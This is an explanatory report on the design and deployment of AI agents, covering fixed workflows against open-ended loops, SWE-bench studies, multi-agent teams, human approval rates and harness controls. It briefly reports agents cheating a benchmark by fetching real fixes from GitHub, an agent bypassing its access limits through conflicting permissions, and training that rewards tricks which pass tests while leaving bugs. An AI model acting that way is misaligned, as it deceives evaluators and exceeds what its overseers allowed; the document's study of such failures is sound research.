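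The developer could add a branch for replacements. But the next customer might have paid half the price with a gift card, or might want to keep the kettle and get a partial refund. With enough branches, the workflow becomes the unmanageable set of rules that OpenAI gives as a reason to build an agent. Anthropic's later guide says sequential workflows handle unfamiliar cases less flexibly, but recommends them for compliance checks and other repeatable processes because they leave a clear audit trail and let developers estimate their cost and examine each stage separately.

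Sending unusual cases to a person works only if the program detects them, and nothing in this case would have led the classifier to label it "other". A simple rule, such as sending any order with a price of zero to a person, could have caught it. The shop could also have an agent investigate the cases that such rules catch. The agent would be able to read orders and policies but not make payments, so it would recommend a refund and a person would decide.

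### Frameworks

Anthropic's 2024 guide advised developers to start by calling the model directly, since many of the patterns take only a few lines of code. Frameworks (libraries of ready-made parts for building agents) handle routine work like calling models and defining tools. But they can also hide the exact prompts and responses, which makes errors harder to find. They can also make it tempting to add unnecessary complexity. Anthropic said wrong assumptions about what a framework was doing were a common source of its customers' errors. If the refund classifier never uses the category "other", for example, the developer needs to see the whole prompt to find out whether the framework left it out.

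OpenAI's guide made a narrower criticism, objecting to frameworks that make developers draw the whole graph in advance. It presented OpenAI's own Agents SDK as a more flexible alternative in which developers write the logic as ordinary code. Harrison Chase, a co-founder of LangChain, replied within days in *How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025), calling some of OpenAI's claims "misguided" but agreeing with much of Anthropic's complaint. He argued that the hard part of building a reliable system is getting the right context to the model at each step, and that ready-made agent abstractions can make this harder. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described the dispute as one between people who want the model to choose the steps and people who want to write them in code.

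Chase defends LangGraph for what it does while a system is running. Workflows and agents both need to recover from faults, show their progress and wait for a person's approval. Developers can build these features themselves, as LangChain acknowledges, or get them from a framework. LangChain's *agent frameworks runtimes and harnesses oh my* later distinguished frameworks, which mainly provide abstractions, from runtimes such as LangGraph, which run agents in production. It classed OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain's own main library as frameworks.

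A framework is hard to justify for the £40 refund, which takes seconds and needs only two prompts and some database queries. It is easier to justify when approval might take a weekend, because otherwise somebody has to write and test code that saves the state and resumes without paying the refund twice. Both designs need a log of every prompt, response and tool call so that someone can explain why the customer was refunded £0. Anthropic's later guide also recommends this kind of tracing, and names LangGraph as one framework for expanding modular agents.

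LangChain doesn't expect any one agent framework to last. Chase (2026) wrote in *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* that the company had built three generations of frameworks, each different from the last, and that frameworks remain useful only if they change as fast as the models do.

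## Do constrained workflows beat open-ended agents in controlled comparisons?

In 2024, the fixed workflow Agentless repaired more software bugs than the open-ended agent SWE-agent when both used GPT-4o, at just over a quarter of the cost. Newer models have solved most problems of this kind with a very simple open-ended loop. Few studies keep the model the same and change only whether the model or a fixed program chooses the steps. Those that do suggest that fixed steps help weaker models most, while stronger models can do as well or better without them, usually at a higher cost.

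### The 2024 contest to fix bugs

SWE-bench contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python packages. A system gets one of these along with the package's code and has to write a patch (a change to the code). Automated tests then check whether the patch works. Developers often use SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes, because it is cheaper to run.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, May 2024) introduced an agent of the same name that explores code with the ReAct loop of thought, action and observation. The agent can search, open files, edit them and run tests in any order until it submits a patch or has spent $4. The paper's main contribution was a set of commands designed for a model. A search lists up to 50 matches, and if there are more, it returns a prompt to narrow the query. The file viewer displays 100 lines at a time, and the editor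 rejects changes that break the code's syntax.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18% of the Lite problems. The same model solved 11% with only an ordinary command line, and 2.7% when it had to write a patch in one go from files that a search program had picked. Small details of the commands also affected the success rate. When search results appeared one at a time, the agent tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or context. Its success rate fell to 12%, below the 15.7% it achieved with no special search command.

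Two months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether bug fixing needed an agent. They argued that agents with so many possible actions easily become confused, and that one wrong step can mislead all the later ones. Their workflow always follows the same stages:

1. **Locate.** The model reads the names of all the files and picks suspicious ones, and a similarity search adds others. For the top three files, the model sees only the headings of the classes and functions. It picks the relevant ones, reads their code and names the places to edit.
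2. **Repair.** The model writes 40 candidate patches, each of which replaces a short stretch of code.
3. **Validate.** The model writes a test that should reproduce the bug. The harness runs this test and the package's existing tests on the candidates, drops the ones that do worse, and submits the patch that occurs most often among the rest.

The table shows SWE-bench Lite results for four systems that used GPT-4o. Xia and colleagues classify the last three as agents and took their results from the public leaderboard or the developers.

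| System | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | 30.7% | not published |
| Moatless | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | 18.3% | $2.53 |

Agentless clearly beat SWE-agent, but it solved only four more problems than AutoCodeRover-v2 (96 against 92), and Moatless cost a fifth as much as Agentless. Some commercial systems, most with little published about their designs, scored up to 43%. These results show that a system could do well without free exploration, but not that free exploration caused SWE-agent's lower score, because Agentless also had 40 patches to choose from.

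Its method of choosing among patches was far from perfect. The model wrote a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of those tests passed with the developers' fix applied. The existing tests and the vote among patches had to compensate for the faulty tests.

### How much comes from trying again?

Also in July 2024, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested how much elaborate agent designs improve on simply repeating attempts (*AI Agents That Matter*). They re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. When code failed the example tests, one agent debugged it, another explored alternative solutions, and the third wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong.

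The team compared them with three much simpler methods. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times until its code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature each time so the answers vary more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody had shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains developers credited to them, because developers hadn't compared their agents with simple retries.

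HumanEval suits retries unusually well because every problem comes with example tests that can check each attempt. The team accepts that the elaborate methods might be worthwhile on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. But the same doubt applies to Agentless, because writing 40 patches and testing them is a form of retrying. A fair comparison would have given SWE-agent 40 attempts and the same tests.

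### Simple loops with newer models

In July 2025, the SWE-bench and SWE-agent team announced on the SWE-bench website that mini-SWE-agent had solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for quality. The program has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a command line, but none of the special commands that had helped GPT-4 Turbo. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it reached 74%, according to the mini-swe-agent project page.

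Scores are now much higher. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that Claude Opus 5.5 with mini-SWE-agent solved 37 of the 45 hardest Verified problems and 93% of 391 easier ones. Verified and Lite contain different problems, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. But GPT-4 Turbo solved only 11% with a bare command line, and better models must explain most of a gap that large.

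Fixed pipelines were still in use in December 2025, when *Nemotron-Cascade* described a simplified version of Agentless for training and testing reasoning models. Fixed stages are convenient for this because training can concentrate on one skill, writing the patch.

Liu and Han tested how much the harness still matters by running seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, which add file tools, long instructions and automatic shortening of the history. On the easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed about 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness.

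There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, whose replies often hit a length limit, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with one DeepSeek model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also found that the gap between harnesses depended on the model, with one harness trailing the best by 10.3 points on one model and 2.1 on another. Costs can vary more than success rates. With one of the models Liu and Han tested, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

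The model chooses the steps in all three of Liu and Han's harnesses, so their results don't settle whether fixed steps help. They do show how easily chance can look like an effect of design. With 45 problems, a real difference of a dozen points shows up only about half the time. In early runs with internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models cheated by fetching the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han cut off access and discarded those runs.

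Some harness features help only while a particular weakness remains. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortens older tool results and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the harness raised the number of problems solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *Harness or Model?* (2026) notes that the change made almost no difference to success when the window was wide.

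### The same model with and without fixed steps

The most direct test comes from optics. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to design microscopic structures that control light, and gave each model three degrees of freedom.

In the fixed workflow, the model makes one call per round and fills in a structured description of the device. Code checks the description, runs a physics simulation and returns the result, for up to five rounds. The second design is an agent that can take notes, inspect files and decide what to do next, but it must run its simulations through the same structured description. The third is an agent that can also write its own simulation code. Each design has a one-hour limit per task.

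The team published percentages for three groups of tasks. Converted back into tasks solved, out of 52, they come to:

| Model | Fixed workflow | Agent with the structured description | Agent writing its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 37 | 43 |

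The first two designs differ mainly in whether the model chooses its own steps. Fixed steps helped the two Gemini 2.5 models a lot but made only a one-task difference for the two strongest models. Sonnet 4.6 gained from writing its own code, not from choosing its own steps. Most of that gain came on tasks that involved recreating devices from published papers, where it solved 18 of 21 instead of 14. On tasks adapted from the laboratory's own past projects, it solved 18 of 20 with its own code and 19 with the fixed workflow.

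With Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent used about 1.4 million tokens per task, while the fixed workflow used about 314,000. The workflow also ruled out some kinds of failure. Across the five models, faulty code, misused tools or misplaced files caused 50 of the coding agents' 115 failures and none of the workflow's 100.

Zhang and colleagues ran each combination once, so Sonnet's lead of five tasks could be chance. The gap of 20 tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash is much less likely to be chance. The model under test also wrote the script that scored its designs, so a model that wrote lenient scripts would score higher.

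### Does a fixed inspection help?

A workflow can also force a check that an agent might skip. *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on programs that predict how rubber, brain tissue and pig skin respond to stretching and other loads. Such a program must obey nine physical rules, including that stretching an elastic material and releasing it must not create energy.

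One model call, the Creator, writes the program. Code checks that it runs, and a second call, the Inspector, judges it against the nine rules. If the Inspector finds a violation, the program goes back to the Creator with the reasons. The team then ran numerical tests on the finished programs to find out which ones obeyed the rules.

| Share of finished programs that broke a rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
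|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 10% | 53% |
| Creator and Inspector | 5% | 40% |
| Inspector could also run the numerical tests | 7% | 17% |

The Inspector seems to help, but Opus's verdicts were poor. In a sample of the programs it rejected, 97% were valid, a higher share than the Creator achieved alone. Since Opus was not picking out the bad programs, the improvement from 10% to 5%, about six programs out of 120, may come from the extra rounds of revision or from chance. Tacke and colleagues consider such caution desirable, though each false alarm requires another round of work.

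The numerical tests made a much bigger difference for Kimi. The team told the Inspector to use them only when it was unsure, to measure what the models themselves understood. Kimi usually ran either all the tests or none, while Opus ran one or two and was sometimes confident that the program followed a rule it broke. Code that ran every test every time would have caught all of these violations, since the same tests defined what counted as valid. When a reliable test exists, letting the model decide whether to run it loses most of the benefit of having a checker.

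### Teams of agents

In June 2025, two companies published opposite advice about splitting work among several agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against it because agents working in parallel can't see each other's decisions, so their pieces may not fit together. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out several others to search in parallel. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Both positions can be right, since searches can often proceed separately, while the parts of a program depend on one another.

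Measurements support that distinction. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and the harness joined their answers. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. All the designs had the same tools and total number of steps. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

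| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks had little work to divide among agents. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which used up steps that the third agent needed. Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

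Kim and colleagues advise against adding agents when one agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That rule fits most of the results in the table, but on the command-line tasks a single agent succeeded well under 45% of the time and teams still hardly helped. The bug-fixing and command-line results also rest on only 20 problems each. The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of wasted computation based on the agents' logs. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

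*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working against each other, and missing or inadequate checks. Agreement on how to classify the failures was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a taxonomy of failures can't show that multi-agent systems fail more often than single agents.

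*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that dividing work among agents can cause. The researchers asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the builders had to choose between them. Either one agent built the program, or a manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent.

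Programs built by teams caught fewer cases. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points lower with two weaker models. Capability didn't predict the size of the gap on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

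The agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program on patient data, and less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but for much less on the recommender.

Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the remedy may work differently with other models.

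### Which tasks suit fixed steps?

Fixed steps are most useful when an expert already knows the right procedure and the model doesn't follow it reliably. *StructureClaw* (2026) tested nine models on 50 structural engineering scenarios, three times each. With a generic setup, they produced a file of the required kind in 87% of attempts, but the structure in it was right in only 25%. Overall success rose from 22% with the generic setup to 83% with a specialised workflow, and every model improved. But the workflow also added engineering guidance and extra checks, so the order of the steps may explain only part of the improvement.

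Constrained workflows do worse than agents when the next step depends on something unexpected. *CAX-Agent* (2026) compared error-recovery methods in software that automates engineering simulations. With no recovery, 69% of runs finished. Fixed repair rules raised that to 77%, and letting the model choose the repair raised it to 93%. Old research code can also fail in ways a designer can't list in advance. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), the same Qwen model reproduced published results more often as an agent than in a workflow of set prompts.

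A sensible compromise is for code to enforce the stages and checks that must always happen, and for the model to decide how to fix problems that arise between them. If a task divides into independent searches, several agents may be worth their cost, but one of them should be responsible for the whole result.

The right amount of structure also depends on the model. The workflow that greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's results only lowered costs for Sonnet 4.6, and it kept Sonnet from writing the code that may have solved more tasks. Developers who change models should therefore repeat the comparison, and rerun a few identical setups to measure random variation. This takes more test cases than most teams collect. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of five percentage points only 80% of the time.

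## How much freedom do organisations give the agents they deploy?

In 2025, most deployed agents took only a few steps before a person intervened. Researchers interviewed 20 teams that year, and 16 had laid out their agents' steps in advance. In an accompanying survey, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps on their own. Developers gave coding agents more freedom in 2026, partly because many had stopped reading approval requests closely.

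### Agents in production

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, each about a system with real users. Fourteen systems were in full production and six were in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and focused on 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

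| Question | Answers from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system choose its steps? | 20 interviewed teams | 16 used structured workflows |
| How many steps does it take before a person intervenes? | 60 survey respondents | 68% said at most ten, 47% said fewer than five |
| How do you evaluate its work? | 31 survey respondents | 74% relied on people |
| What is your biggest challenge? | 29 survey respondents | 38% said "core technical performance" |

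Short runs give errors less chance to accumulate before a person can catch them.

The figures in the last two rows are rough. Even a random sample of 31 people would leave a margin of about 15 percentage points on either side of the 74%, and this sample wasn't random. Pan and colleagues describe the biggest challenge as reliability, but "core technical performance" also covers speed, scale and computing resources. Still, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of more than 1,300 professionals from around the start of 2026, is consistent with their view, as 32% named quality as a top barrier to putting agents into production.

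"Structured workflow" is also a broad label. In some of the 16 systems, the builders chose the stages but gave the model considerable freedom within each one.

### What the constraints look like

One of the systems helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up what the patient's insurance covers, assesses whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order, but the model works out how to complete each stage. A second model scores its confidence in each result, and people review the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the others. Without these reviews, the team would learn of a mistake only when it caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

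Another system investigates faults in a company's online services. It has read-only access, so it can diagnose a fault, write a bug report and propose a plan, but an engineer has to carry out the plan. The agent can use only simplified versions of the production tools, which the team wrote itself. A wrong diagnosis can still waste an engineer's time, but the agent can't shut down the wrong server. Even an obvious fix has to wait until an engineer is available.

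Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed plan. That agent updates programs to work with newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox that mirrors the real system, and its changes go live only after automated checks pass. The team could allow this freedom because code is unusually easy to check. Most of the other systems had no fast, automatic way to test whether an answer was right.

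Human review was also practical because users could usually wait. Of 53 survey respondents, 66% said a response could take minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that could work in the background. An agent that talks to customers on the phone, by contrast, can't pause for a supervisor after every few steps.

One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but the agent could bypass those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

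The study doesn't show that constraints made these systems succeed, because it has no comparison group of failed projects with freer agents. Prototypes in the wider survey ran for more steps than deployed systems. Builders may tighten the limits before release, or the freer prototypes may never be released. The researchers found participants largely through their own professional networks and at events about agents, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

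The data also predate the models of 2026. Teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or o3. Better models don't immediately lead to looser limits, because an agent's prompts and tests depend on how a particular model behaves. One team had to keep older models alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its workflows.

### Few approval steps in public workflows

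A study of workflows that people share online found much less human control. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. n8n, like the AutoGPT Platform, lets people build automated workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. The researchers examined the files that define the workflows but didn't run the workflows themselves. From each model call, their software followed the connections for up to six blocks to check whether the output could reach an outside service, such as email, Slack or a database.

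| Control between the model and an outside service | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| None detected | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Approval by a person | 167 | 2.8% |
| No route to an outside service | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No model call that the software could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

Even among the 4,268 workflows with a route to an outside service, only 4% had an approval step.

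Error handling was also limited. About 30% of the workflows had any, and only 11% had error handling that Tang and colleagues could link to the model's output. The most common settings made a block continue after an error, retry, or pass something on even when it had no normal output. Few workflows had a block that stopped the run or a separate error-recovery procedure. Retrying helps when a server is briefly unavailable, but continuing after an error can send an empty or faulty result to the next block.

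One of the more careful workflows processes invoices that users upload to Slack. A model extracts the supplier and the amount, then code repairs the format, checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. If the case is ambiguous, a person chooses on Slack whether to record the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it. But if the model misreads the amount on a new invoice, the result could pass all these checks, because none of them compares it with the original document.

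### Why both studies can be right

The two studies looked at different kinds of system. Pan and colleagues asked about systems that organisations had decided to release to users, whereas many public n8n workflows are tutorials or demonstrations, and someone who copies one can add an approval step before using it. The stakes are also often lower in the n8n workflows. Their most common use of a model was to generate text, such as a social media post, and a bad post usually does less harm than a wrong decision about medical treatment.

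People may also check the output outside the workflow. One of the n8n examples sorts incoming email, writes replies and saves them as drafts for the user to send. The user still decides what goes out, but Tang and colleagues counted only explicit approval steps as human control, so this workflow probably wouldn't qualify. The method can also overstate human control, because a workflow counted as having human approval even if only one of its routes included an approval step.

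The studies all found that language models mostly work inside a structure that someone set in advance. They differ on how often a person checks the result before it takes effect. A business that copies a public workflow unchanged may get the fixed steps without the human check.

### How long coding agents run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chooses its own steps, so users control it largely by approving its actions and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

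Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user request led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average is close to the ten-step limit that most systems in the production survey stayed within, although the two studies may count steps differently. The sessions differ from those systems in who chose the steps, with users making about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Requests from users with more expertise in the task led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. These figures leave out runs with no user present, which may be much longer.

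People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

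That is plausible, but the experienced group is unusual. The approval data cover only people who joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. The most common reasons for interrupting were also to add technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so interruptions aren't mainly a safety measure.

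Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% (about 8,000) looked irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying records for privacy reasons. It also couldn't see reviews that took place later in a customer's system.

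Anthropic concludes that models can handle more freedom than people give them. Between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also cites METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but agents have done much worse on ordinary work inside companies than on METR's benchmark.

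### Have the limits loosened?

Organisations have given coding agents more freedom. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans so that a classifier screens the agent's actions instead. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The new default adds a check for people who had switched the requests off, but people who read the requests lose that chance to review actions. Anthropic says that internal and outside research suggests the new default is safer than the way a typical user handles requests.

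User approval may not be a high bar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the team's own interviews and survey, from mid-2026, suggest that many people pay little attention. Of 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time.

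*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among 203 developers in August and September 2026. Although 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was nearly as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%). A review of the finished code can miss what an agent did while writing it, such as deleting data or reading a password.

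Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions less carefully than others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

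Many people still say they would never give agents certain kinds of access. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Yet 21% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they often approve requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without reviewing them closely. Neither survey used a representative sample, and both relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour.

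How much freedom an agent gets depends more on the developer than on the kind of work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the freedom they granted, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained about 2%. A company that leaves the settings to its staff may therefore have agents doing the same work under very different levels of supervision.

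These surveys concern software development, so it is less clear whether organisations have loosened the limits on other kinds of agent. At least one platform outside ordinary software companies has kept human approval as the default. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computations. An agent can edit files in the user's project folders freely, but it must ask before submitting a computation or changing files elsewhere in the user's home folder, which could include its own permission settings. As of November 2026, the team had not put any type of action in the highest category of freedom, which requires no confirmation.

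## Why did open-ended loops return?

Open-ended loops returned largely because AI companies began training models to work in them. From late 2024, these companies rewarded models for completing many-step tasks whose results a program could check, and the models got much better at noticing a failure and trying something else. Agent builders could then stop dictating the order of the steps. They moved their constraints into the harness, which limits what an agent can access and how long it can run, and sets the checks its work must pass before anyone accepts it.

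### Training on whole tasks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for the Australian government, attributes much of today's agents' ability to techniques such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a developer gives a model a program with a known bug and lets it attempt the repair eight times. Each attempt is a full trajectory of reading, editing and running code. Automated tests give the attempt a reward of 1 if the bug is gone and 0 if it isn't. In one common method, training adjusts the model according to how far each reward is from the group's average. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the choices in the six failed attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each.

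Nobody has to label the good steps. An attempt that breaks something at step 5 and repairs it at step 9 earns the full reward, so a model can learn to recover from its own mistakes. But the model learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, so developers need tasks that it solves only some of the time. The method also rewards anything that passes the tests, including a trick that leaves the bug in place.

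Software suits this training because a program can check the result quickly. Reid and colleagues call software "somewhat the exception rather than the rule". Only a qualified lawyer can judge legal work, and there is no correct answer to compare a long-range plan with.

Models also learned to reason between tool calls. ReAct had produced a similar pattern in 2022 by putting worked examples in the prompt, but newer models learn it in training. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 was given an image to analyse but no steps to follow. It searched the web for context, wrote code to enlarge part of the picture, searched again and then answered.

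Context windows also grew. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 could take in about 8,000 tokens, which a few files of code would fill, while leading models of 2025 could take in 200,000 or more. These changes came close together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the return of open-ended loops.

### Deep research and Claude Code

OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025. It spends minutes searching the web, reading pages and following up what it finds, then writes a report with citations. An open-ended loop fits this job because nobody can know in advance how many searches a question needs. The Decoder argues that products like this made 2025 the year of agents after all, although few users noticed they were using agents. A reader can open the cited pages, but no test checks whether the report left out the most important source.

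Claude Code, which Anthropic released the same month, gets much better feedback. Suppose the shop from the refund example asks it why the refund program pays £0 for a faulty replacement kettle. One run might go like this:

1. The agent searches the code for "refund" and reads the file that calculates the amount. The file uses the price stored with the order, which is zero for a replacement.
2. It writes a test in which a customer returns the replacement for a £35 kettle. The test fails, because the program pays £0.
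3. It edits the code to use the price of the original order.
4. It runs all the program's tests. The new one passes, but an older one now fails, because a customer who has already had a refund on the original kettle would be paid twice.
5. It reads the failure message, adds a check for earlier refunds and runs the tests again. They all pass.

The developer didn't have to foresee the double refund. Agentless, a 2024 bug-fixing workflow with fixed steps, also tested its patches, but it couldn't return to the repair stage when a test failed. The tests still can't show whether the shop's policy allows refunds on replacements. If it doesn't, the agent has introduced a new bug even though every test passes.

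### Where the constraints went

Developers now use the term "harness engineering" for designing the software around a model. Microsoft explained its harness in May 2026, according to @IT's *「最新モデルの最強補完」は終わってる* (2026). The harness builds a new prompt on every round for the coding agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code, so the agent works from the current state of the files. Between rounds, the harness checks whether the agent has reached its limit on tool calls or the user has cancelled. It also runs a "stop hook", which inspects the agent's state and determines whether the agent may finish or has to keep working. These checks address both of AutoGPT's stopping problems, running forever and quitting early, although the hook depends on an accurate test for finished work.

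Sandboxes and permissions matter more as runs get longer, because nobody watches every step. The model can request an action, but the harness controls which folders the agent may change, whether it can use the network and which actions need a person's approval. These rules still apply at step 500, even if the agent is no longer following its instructions.

On a long run, the harness still has to summarise older parts of the record, which developers call compaction. GitHub found that cutting too much is counterproductive, according to @IT's *「トークンを削ったのにコストが増えた」 GitHubが明かすAIコーディング“効率化の落とし穴*. It tested a tool that shortens command output before the agent reads it. Individual results got shorter, but when the missing part mattered, the agent reopened the original or ran the command again. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer. An early version of GitHub's own compressor also lowered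 the success rate. GitHub now shortens only repetitive output, such as installation logs, and keeps the full text where the agent can fetch it. Removing unused line numbers from files, which the agent didn't need, cut model costs by about 5% in GitHub's benchmark.

Progress notes let agents continue a job from one session to the next. Without them, The Decoder reports, agents try to do too much at once, or an agent in a later session declares the job complete too soon. To prevent this, Claude Code has a first agent create a progress file and save an initial version of the code. Each later agent reads the file, does a limited piece of work and updates it. OpenAI describes a similar method in an engineer's demonstration from December 2025, in which its coding agent Codex translated a software tool into another language. Codex kept a written plan throughout and created a "watchdog" agent to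 compare the work with the requirements.

Spending limits mattered more once users started paying by the token. GitHub switched its Copilot coding assistant to token billing in June 2026 because a quick question and a session of several hours had been using the same amount of a user's allowance. AI Central's *The Agentic Bill Comes Due* quotes a developer who said one request on a large project cost more than $6.

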